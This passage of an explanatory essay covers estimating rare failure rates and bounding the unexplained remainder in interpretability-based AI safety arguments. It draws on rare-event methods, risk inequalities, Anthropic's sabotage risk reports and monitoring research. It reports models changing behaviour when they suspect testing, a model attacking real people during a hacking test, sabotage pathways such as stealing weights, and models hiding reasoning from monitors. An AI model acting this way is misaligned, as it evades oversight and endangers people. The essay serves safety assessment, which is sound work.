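n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
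| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A million trials without a failure are still compatible with 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. 95% confidence means that if 20 systems each fail at a rate of exactly 3/n, about one of them will complete n trials without a failure.

The trials have to match the claim. If the program that checks for failures catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75 in a million. If the million runs consist of 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, they count as only 1,000 trials for estimating how common dangerous prompts are, and up to 0.3% of prompts could still be dangerous. Small disagreements build up over a generated text, so each trial should generate as much text as a real use would.

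A researcher can apply the rule to the remainder by running the network and its replacement model (without error nodes) on the same inputs and counting a failure whenever the remainder raises the harm score by at least the safety margin m. The chance of harm is at most the chance of such a failure plus the chance that the explained part's score comes within m of the threshold.

But the same million runs could test the network's outputs directly, and the rule of three would give the same limit without any explanation of the network. Measuring the remainder has the advantage of giving a number for every run, not just a pass or a fail. If m is 5, a million runs in which the remainder never adds more than 0.2 are more reassuring than a million in which it once adds 4.9. Most methods for rarer events depend on this difference, which the rule of three ignores.

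### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution, in which failures are common, then weights them to correct for the difference. Suppose a failure happens on one input in a million, and a researcher finds a way to generate inputs that makes it happen on one in ten. If each failing input is 100,000 times as likely under the new method as under the old one, it gets a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and it takes only a few hundred samples.

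In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as random Python code or Spanish words. For each kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

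Two of the methods use importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search towards inputs that make the token more likely. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, needs no examples of the rare output. It splits each final activation into two uncorrelated pieces, a and b, then combines every a with every b. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number.

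However, the methods often gave estimates of exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the input searches frequently found no example of the rarest outputs and returned zero, which is the worst kind of error for a safety argument because it makes the model appear safer than it is.

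In the experiments, the decomposition avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It can also underestimate, because it treats a and b as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Suppose both are zero except on one input in 1,000, where both have size 5 and their signs vary independently. Their correlation is zero, and their sum reaches 10 on one input in 4,000. Treating them as independent gives one in 4 million, which underestimates the risk a thousandfold.

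Parulekar and Liu proposed a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it takes eight rounds to reach the target and a tenth of the population is kept in each, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The copies have to follow a realistic distribution, so the method fits one to real activations. Some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution was inaccurate in its tails.

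Parulekar and Liu found that splitting did better than the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with it on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Underestimates are the more serious error in a safety argument, so the decomposition may be the better choice there even though it is less accurate.

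None of these studies estimated a remainder, but their methods would apply to one. In splitting, the levels could be increases in the harm score due to the remainder. A researcher would keep the tenth of the prompts with the largest increases, vary them, and repeat. Text is hard to vary in small steps, which is one reason to vary activations instead, though some of the varied activations may not correspond to any text. The decomposition could combine the explained part of one activation with the reconstruction error from another, which would test many pairings that never occurred in the sample. A linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error, so a researcher would first have to move that predictable part from the error to the explained part.

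### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the top token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. When a model chooses tokens at random, it may refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt another time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the top token. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

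To estimate such probabilities with fewer runs, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that made the model less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could check this only for requests where 10,000 ordinary samples had produced at least one harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't validate their smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

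A researcher could build a similar unsafe version by doubling the remainder (the reconstruction error) at one layer. If the error pushes the model towards harmful answers, doubling it should make them more common, and the weights would convert the result into an estimate for the original model. If harmful answers didn't become more common, the method would save nothing, but the researcher would learn that the error probably doesn't cause them.

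### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Sometimes no available method produces the failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst few prompts in a small test to estimate how bad the worst of many future prompts will be. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a certain behaviour and convert p to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and fit a straight line through them.

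The method assumes that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. It should be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which gives a probability of 1.7%. From a test with 1,000 prompts, the method would therefore predict a serious problem at 100,000, although no prompt in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it.

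Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using the probability of one specific harmful answer. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores, because the ordinary cases determined the shape of the curve's tail.

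The same idea could apply to the size of the remainder's effect. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the remainder adds more than 2 to the harm score on one input in 10, more than 3 on one in 100, and more than 4 on one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 1, so with a margin of 7, the remainder should cause a failure on about one input in a million. But if, above 4, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 1.5, failures are ten times as common, and the ten test inputs above 3 are too few to estimate that increase very precisely.

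This extrapolation covers three orders of magnitude, the furthest Jones and colleagues tested their method. It also assumes that whatever causes the largest observed effects will cause the larger, unobserved ones too. If a particular phrase adds 50 to the score but appears in one input in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 inputs will probably not include it. Extrapolating the length of the reconstruction error instead of its effect is riskier, because the output of later layers may change little for errors up to some length and sharply for longer ones.

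### Presuming independence

The other approach is to reason about the unexplained terms themselves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which mathematicians often use informally when they have no proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the basic rule, which is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are not. Finding such an argument changes the estimate, whereas new information can't overturn a proof. Heuristic arguments are therefore weaker than proofs, but they can give an answer where proofs give none.

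Suppose the remainder consists of 10,000 small terms, each of which raises or lowers the harm score by 0.01, and the safety margin is 6. If all the terms are positive, they add up to 100, so a worst-case bound can't exclude a failure. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A failure then requires a total six times the typical size, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

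Suppose the terms have an unnoticed common cause. One input in 10,000 is about poisons, which makes each term positive with a probability of 55% instead of 50%. On these inputs, the average total is 10,000 × 0.01 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 10, so the total nearly always exceeds the margin of 6. The overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the earlier estimate.

The shared cause is very hard to detect statistically. The correlation between any two terms is about one in a million, and the variance of the total rises by only 1%. A researcher who checked thousands of pairs for correlation would find nothing and might conclude that it was safe to presume independence. Once told of the shared cause, the researcher can easily correct the estimate by estimating the total separately for texts about poisons and for all other texts, then combining the two.

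Ordinary sampling would also have exposed the problem, because 30,000 random inputs would contain about three failures. Sampling and heuristic arguments therefore complement each other, since any shared cause that produces failures at a rate above 3/n will probably show up in n trials. But the estimate of one in a billion depends entirely on there being no rarer shared cause.

The risk estimate in a safety argument can depend on who looks for reasons to revise it, because a developer could report only the correlations that lower it. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a procedure that would estimate a quantity from a set of arguments about it. Their main open problem is whether any such procedure can accept sound uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious ones. Until somebody solves it, a reviewer has to judge each argument individually.

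### The Alignment Research Center's results

Christiano, Neyman and Xu, like Wu and Hilton, did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to turn heuristic arguments into a practical way to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if all three conditions share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

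ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, using about the same amount of computation. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure, not from the pattern of its outputs. Suppose it has no information about the structure and the output is 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. Random sampling would estimate an average of 1, while ARC's algorithm would use the value 1 for only those 100 inputs and assume its default average, say 0, for all the others.

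This forces the explanation to account for the behaviour. If an algorithm of this kind can match sampling on every network, ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. However, the explanation may be as long and as hard to read as the network, in which case a reviewer would have to trust the algorithm without understanding what it had found. ARC also needs a way to find the explanation, which it conjectures should take no more computation than training the network.

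The results so far are for much simpler objects. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center developed an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the size of the region where many randomly chosen half-spaces overlap, and extended it to problems such as how often a random logical formula is true. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported in 2026 that another algorithm can sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. If N is a million, that is a probability of one in 100 million, and a million samples would have only a 1% chance of containing even one example.

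Those networks had random weights, which makes their activations easy to describe statistically. Training creates the shared causes that break the presumption of independence, so it is unclear how much of this success will carry over to trained networks. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but didn't outperform ordinary training. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's new executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

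### When the tested cases are not the real ones

These estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs, which can change in deployment. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of K. With K = 1,000, a million trials without a failure give a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in deployment. An attacker who can send the same prompt every time makes K so large that the limit is useless.

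Even harmless-looking changes to a prompt can greatly increase the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. They also successfully forecast the risk from unseen prompts, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen prompt probably had a closely related prompt in the test set. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of prompt.

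A second problem arises when the remainder is largest on dangerous inputs. This is plausible for SAEs, because they learn from ordinary text and are more likely to lack features for rare subjects. Suppose the remainder is large on one input in 1,000, and one input in 10,000 is a dangerous request. The two coincide once in 10 million inputs if they are independent, but once in 10,000 if the remainder is large on every dangerous request.

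The obvious remedy is to sample the dangerous requests separately. If 3,000 of them produce no large remainder, the rate within that group is below 0.1%, and the rate over all inputs is below one in 10 million, without any assumption of independence. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. The descriptions of the parts are also least certain for rare subjects. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds the error in measuring how well a concept matches a neuron. For one common measure, a concept present in one sample in 1,000 needs about 250 times as many samples as one present in half of them.

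Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic said little about the size or direction of the effect. If such awareness always made a model behave safely, only the other 57% of trials would count. A million clean trials would then count as 570,000, and the limit would rise from 3 to about 5 in a million. This small increase assumes that the model is equally suspicious of all prompts. If it recognizes every dangerous request as a test, no trials with dangerous requests count, and the rule of three gives no limit for those requests.

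Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a test of its hacking abilities. In replications, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A failure rate measured in tests can therefore be too high or too low, and a researcher can't correct it without knowing which.

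Evaluators can try to discard the affected trials by reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Measuring the remainder during real use avoids much of the problem, since the inputs are the ones that matter and the model has less evidence that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed model in this way and updating the forecast as evidence arrives. But collecting the first million uses without a failure exposes real people to whatever the tests missed, so this method is suitable only for failures that a developer can tolerate.

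## Writing the remainder into a safety argument

A bound on the remainder is only one premise of a safety argument. The writer must also state which harm the argument rules out, for which use of the network, and how risky the explained part is on its own.

### Stating the argument

Suppose a company wants a language model to process invoices. The model either approves an invoice for payment or passes it to a member of staff, and the company wants to be confident that it will almost never approve a fraudulent one. Researchers have also built a replacement model, in which an explanation's features do some of the original's computation. The company could set out its argument like this:

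| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model approves a fraudulent invoice is below one in a million per invoice |
| Use | Invoices of up to two pages from registered suppliers, processed by this version of the model |
| Explained part | The replacement model, run without error nodes |
| Evidence about the explained part | A proof or an inspection of its features, showing that it approves a fraud at most twice in ten million invoices |
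| Remainder | Whatever makes the original's decision differ from the replacement's |
| Evidence about the remainder | How often the decisions differ, and how often the difference lets a fraud through |

With error nodes, the replacement would match the original on every input, and comparing the two would reveal nothing about the remainder.

The evidence applies only to the stated use. If the company starts accepting invoices from anyone, fraudsters can send in hundreds of variations until one works, and the old disagreement rate no longer means much.

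### The risk inequality

Whenever the original causes harm, the replacement either would have caused harm on the same input or would not. Therefore

P(original harms) = P(both harm) + P(only the original harms)

The two models can't both cause harm more often than the replacement does, so

P(original harms) ≤ P(replacement harms) + P(only the original harms)

The last term is the disagreement rate multiplied by the share of disagreements in which only the original causes harm. The inequality holds without any independence assumptions, but all the probabilities must refer to the same distribution of inputs.

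Suppose the target is one in a million, the replacement's risk is 2 in ten million, and the models disagree on one invoice in 1,000. The remainder can then add at most 8 in ten million, so the harmful share of the disagreements must be below

0.0000008 / 0.001 = 0.0008

or 8 in 10,000. By the rule of three, researchers can show this with 95% confidence if they examine 3/0.0008 = 3,750 independent disagreements and find no harmful ones. Disagreements in which the original passed the invoice to staff are harmless by definition, so nobody has to investigate those.

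However, the researchers need about 3.75 million invoices to find 3,750 disagreements, whereas they could have tested the original directly with 3 million. A better replacement model doesn't change this:

| Disagreement rate | Harmful share allowed | Clean disagreements needed | Invoices needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 in a million | 375,000 | 3.75 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 3,750 | 3.75 million |
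| 1 in 100,000 | 8 in 100 | 38 | 3.75 million |

The replacement reduces the amount of human judgement needed. A computer can compare two decisions almost instantly, but an investigator may need an hour to decide whether an invoice is fraudulent. At that rate, one person would need about two years to judge 3,750 disagreements and about 1,500 years to judge 3 million invoices.

The calculation also assumes that the replacement's risk is 2 in ten million. Showing that by sampling would require 15 million clean invoices, so the figure has to come from a proof or from an understanding of the features. If neither is available, it is simpler to test the original directly.

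The figure of 3,750 assumes that none of the disagreements examined is harmful. To allow for one harmful disagreement, the researchers need to examine about 5,900, and they have to choose that number in advance, because continuing until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the confidence level. The other two estimates may be wrong as well. If all three have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. Reducing this to 5% requires about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises 3,750 to about 5,100.

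For longer outputs, the researchers also have to define disagreement. The replacement and the original will word almost every long text differently, so a word-by-word comparison would give a disagreement rate close to 1. A looser comparison, such as whether both models call the same tools with the same settings, works as long as any two outputs that agree under it are either both harmful or both harmless. If the comparison ignores the text of an email and the harm is in that text, the inequality no longer holds.

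### Arguing that the remainder has too little capacity

If there are too many disagreements to judge, a developer might argue that the remainder is too small to contain the harmful computation, because designing a weapon or planning a fraud takes many steps.

The size of the error vector is a poor measure of how much information the error can carry. Suppose an activation has 1,000 entries and later layers can distinguish 16 levels of error in each. The error can then carry 4,000 bits per token, and shrinking the vector reduces that number only if later layers can no longer tell the levels apart.

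A developer could force such a limit by adding noise. If the error has variance S in each entry and the noise has variance N, then by information theory the error can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per entry. When S and N are equal, the limit is half a bit per entry, or 500 bits per token. When the noise is ten times as large as the error (S/N = 0.01), the limit falls to about 7 bits per token. But an SAE that explains 95% of the variance leaves an error 22% as long as the activation, so this noise would be more than twice as long as the activation. It would drown out the explained part too, and do more damage than deleting the error.

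Even 7 bits may be enough to cause harm. If the explained part already encodes how to commit fraud, because it has learned to recognize fraud, the remainder only has to supply a trigger, which can be a single bit. A capacity argument can therefore rule out harmful computation that happens entirely inside the remainder, but not harm to which the remainder contributes one small step.

A more practical test would be to ablate all the known features, leaving only the remainder (the reconstruction error), and train the later layers to perform the harmful task from it. If the layers still fail after extensive training, the remainder alone probably isn't enough for the task, although poor training could also explain the failure. Success wouldn't show that the original model uses the remainder this way.

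The remainder also currently has a large effect on ability. When an SAE's reconstruction reduces GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute, the lost part accounts for a gap as large as the one between two generations of models. It is hard to argue that a gap this large leaves no room for anything dangerous.

### Restricting the claim to one behaviour

An error matters to a narrow claim only if it affects the behaviour the claim covers. Suppose the harm requires the model to produce one particular token, such as "approve", and the error vector has length 4 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. If the token's direction has length 1, an error pointing along it changes the token's score by 4, while a randomly oriented error typically changes it by 4/√1,000, or about 0.13. Real errors are not randomly oriented, so to claim a bound below 4, researchers have to measure the largest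 effect on the token's score over the stated inputs.

The usual failure is that the model can cause the same harm another way. A model that never approves a fraudulent invoice might still change the supplier's bank details in the company's records, and a claim about approvals wouldn't cover that.

Developers can deal with this by making several narrow claims. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its developers or users. The team listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, including the model tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights, and sabotaging government decisions. For each, the team identified the critical action the model would have to take and argued that this action was unlikely.

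If nine pathways each have a risk below one in ten million, their total risk is below nine in ten million, whether or not they are independent. Meeting a target of one in a million then requires everything missing from the list to contribute less than one in ten million in total, and there is no obvious way to measure that. Bowman's team kept refining the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out those nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly.

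### Deploying the replacement model

The term for disagreements disappears if the company deploys the replacement model instead of the original. The company then has to measure how much performance it loses, and with today's methods it loses a lot. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best available SAEs at a single layer typically made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining whole circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which may increase the loss. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the general point but replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so the conversion to compute is uncertain.

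The loss may be acceptable if the model is used only for a narrow task. If that task is processing invoices, for example, and the replacement does it almost as well as the original, it doesn't matter that the replacement is worse at writing poetry.

The replacement may have lost safeguards along with abilities, since the original's tendency to refuse a request could depend on something in the reconstruction error. The company must therefore repeat its safety tests on the replacement. Training the replacement further to recover the lost performance can bring back unexplained computation.

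Researchers can also run the features without fully understanding them. The replacement uses the exact strength of every feature, whereas researchers understand each one through a short description such as "mentions of late payment". A strength of 3.7 might have a different effect from 3.2 for reasons the description leaves out. Deploying the replacement removes the original's reconstruction error but not this part of the remainder.

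For simple decisions, the company can keep most of the original's performance by running both models and approving an invoice only if both approve it. A fraudulent invoice gets through only if the replacement approves it, so the risk is at most the replacement's 2 in ten million. Nobody has to judge disagreements between the models to establish this. The company pays to run two models, and at most one additional invoice in 1,000 goes to staff. This doesn't work for long texts, where the models nearly always differ.

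### Adding other evidence

A bound that is too weak alone may still be useful alongside other safeguards. Suppose the risk inequality gives a limit of 5 in a million, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions before the company pays. If the monitor works equally well on harmful decisions that come from the remainder, the combined limit is 5 in ten million, which meets the target. But the monitor may catch only half of those decisions, perhaps because its designers relied on the same explanation. If most of the risk comes from the remainder, the combined limit is then about 2.5 in a million.

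Researchers therefore have to measure how well the monitor performs specifically on harmful disagreements. If these are too rare to collect, a separate team could create artificial ones, for instance by amplifying the reconstruction error until the model misbehaves. How well the results apply to natural failures depends on how closely the artificial ones resemble them.

Bowman reports that Anthropic had once hoped to combine three largely independent arguments: that the model was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would notice and intervene if it tried. None was strong enough for current models. Without monitoring, the models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but the team couldn't rule out rare situations that would push a model out of its normal persona.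 No leading company had all the monitoring infrastructure the third argument required.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

In an early version of its scaling policy, which sets rules for handling more capable models, Anthropic suggested that it might one day use interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. It described this as an unsolved research problem. In a 2024 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roger Grosse presented three sketches of components for future safety cases, based on mechanistic interpretability, on controlling the model from outside, and on analysing the incentives that training had given it. He cautioned that the post was not an official plan and did not represent the company's views, and that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

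*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first report about a deployed model. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. They did not find these general points sufficient, so they also analysed each pathway separately.

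The document is called a risk report because it describes the existing risk and doesn't claim to have met a predetermined limit. Bowman adds that in other fields the term "safety case" often implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The report's conclusion is in words, so a reviewer can't put it directly into the risk inequality.

Preparing the report took about six months and involved hundreds of people. The team spent most of that time finding out what would happen in particular situations, such as who would see a strange action by the model and how quickly they would respond. They found that two or three of the pathways depended on a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking, and that an interpretability method they had not prioritized could make part of the argument much stronger.

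Anthropic gave an internal team and the non-profit evaluator METR access to unpublished evidence. Both sets of reviewers endorsed the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. According to METR (2025), the report also claimed to cover future models within a stated scope. Extending a claim about the remainder in this way would be hard to justify, because a new model has a new remainder even when it behaves similarly in tests.

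Anthropic has since produced more of these reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it could read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen specific questions. Outside scrutiny has not become routine, however. As thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

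Interpretability has become more prominent in audits of new models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the language model learns to describe an activation in English, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the team checked these findings with other methods.

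The natural language autoencoder also has a remainder, which is everything about the activation that the second copy can't rebuild from the English text. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a fluent description may be wrong. This is less of a problem when an auditor uses a description as a lead and confirms it independently, but it would be a serious problem if a developer cited the absence of alarming descriptions as evidence that nothing was wrong.

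### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the safety cases proposed for advanced AI with those in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term without most of the practice behind it. In these industries, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until retirement, and records how engineers identified each hazard and what they did about it. AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model, and tend to argue that it is safe because its developers tested it and found no problems. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

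They also object to a published template that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Much interpretability evidence would have the same flaw in a safety case. For example, a safety case might cite an SAE that explains 95% of the variance as evidence that the model will not approve a fraud, without explaining why the first supports the second. The risk inequality is one way to connect them, and it shows that variance is the wrong measurement.

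Feakins and colleagues use the term residual risk for the risk that remains after engineers have eliminated the hazards they can and reduced the others. A named person or organization, the risk owner, must decide whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

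The remainder fits this framework quite well. A developer could record its size, the attempts to reduce it, and the name of whoever accepted the rest. But the standard could also excuse too much. Because widening an SAE's dictionary brings diminishing returns, a developer could reasonably argue that widening it further wasn't worthwhile. That would show a sensible effort, but the remaining error could still contain the harmful computation.

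The comparison with engines is also limited because nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive, the way an engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker turbine blade will be. Safety arguments therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product in AI than in aviation. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods to work poorly on large neural networks, and accept qualitative arguments as legitimate evidence.

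Still, a developer can record some decisions about the remainder long before deployment, including whether to train the network with sparse weights, whether to confine a dangerous subject to one region, and whether to keep the tools for detecting deception out of training. A reviewer needs to know if the developer has trained against those tools, and testing the finished model may not reveal it.

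### How much interpretability can assure

Some researchers think the best response is to shrink the remainder until it no longer matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal as a kind of MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and wrote that recent breakthroughs gave it a real chance of success. The main argument is that a deceptive model can produce the answers its testers want, but the computation behind those answers would be much harder to fake.

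Nanda used to share this view but no longer expects interpretability to give highly reliable protection. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A small calculation shows why the two results differ so much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a tool detects deception in 60% of deceptive models and raises a false alarm for 1% of honest ones:

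- If the tool detects deception, the chance that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 87%.
- If it detects nothing, the chance falls from 10% to 4.3%.

A clean result would bring the chance below 0.1% only if the tool detected more than 99% of deceptive models. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models they have trained to deceive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents with access to their tool did better on a test of this kind. But researchers can't measure the rate on models that learned to deceive on their own and haven't been caught.

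Supporters of near-complete explanations can reply that finding no deception in the explained part of a network is weak evidence only because the remainder is unbounded. If researchers could prove that the remainder had no significant effect on a behaviour, the same finding would be strong evidence against deception. AI systems may also soon do most of the work of explaining networks, so it is risky to extrapolate from what human researchers have managed so far.

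This reply is logically correct, but the bound it needs doesn't exist for any large model. Proofs become vacuous even on tiny networks, and the adversarial search in VPD made a small language model's predictions much worse than guessing. More work might solve the problem, but a safety argument written today can't assume that it will.

Nanda still sees reason to invest in interpretability. According to Henry, Nanda thinks that no current line of research, interpretability included, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but that making earlier systems safer would be enough to justify the investment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model often showed signs of being aware that it was being tested, so researchers altered its activations to suppress this awareness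 and examined how it behaved. The test didn't require a complete account of the model, though suppressing the known signs of awareness could leave others in the remainder.

Lindsey takes a similar position in the December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability work. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

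The update also gives two reasons why the team can't wait for better tools. First, developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, models have attacked real people and systems, and investigators need to find out what the models were "thinking" at the time.

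For a safety argument, the pragmatists at present have a better case than those who still hope for near-complete explanations. Researchers can check whether a monitor catches more failures, but they had no good way to tell whether a more complete explanation was bringing them closer to safety. A monitor's measured detection rate can also go into the calculation with its uncertainty, while "most of the model is explained" can't. Those who want near-complete explanations could object that a field working to deadlines of 6 to 18 months may never bound the remainder, because each project will stop when its tool becomes useful. High-stakes claims about a model that might hide its intentions will still need some limit on what the monitor can't detect, because a detection rate covers only the failures that researchers know how to produce.

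### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a safety argument based on an explanation by parts could begin with these questions:

1. What exactly counts as harm, and who decides in unclear cases?
2. Which inputs and which version of the model does the claim cover, and can an attacker choose the inputs?
3. Did the replacement model run without error nodes, and did it calculate its own attention patterns?
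4. What is the evidence for the replacement's own level of risk?
5. How often do the two models disagree over the full length of a real use, and how many of those disagreements has somebody judged?
6. Does the limit on the remainder come from a proof, a search or a sample? If it comes from a search, was the damage still increasing when the search stopped?
7. How well do the other safeguards work when the remainder causes the harm?
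8. Has anyone trained the model against the tool that supplies the evidence?
9. Who has accepted the remaining risk, and what finding would make them withdraw the model?
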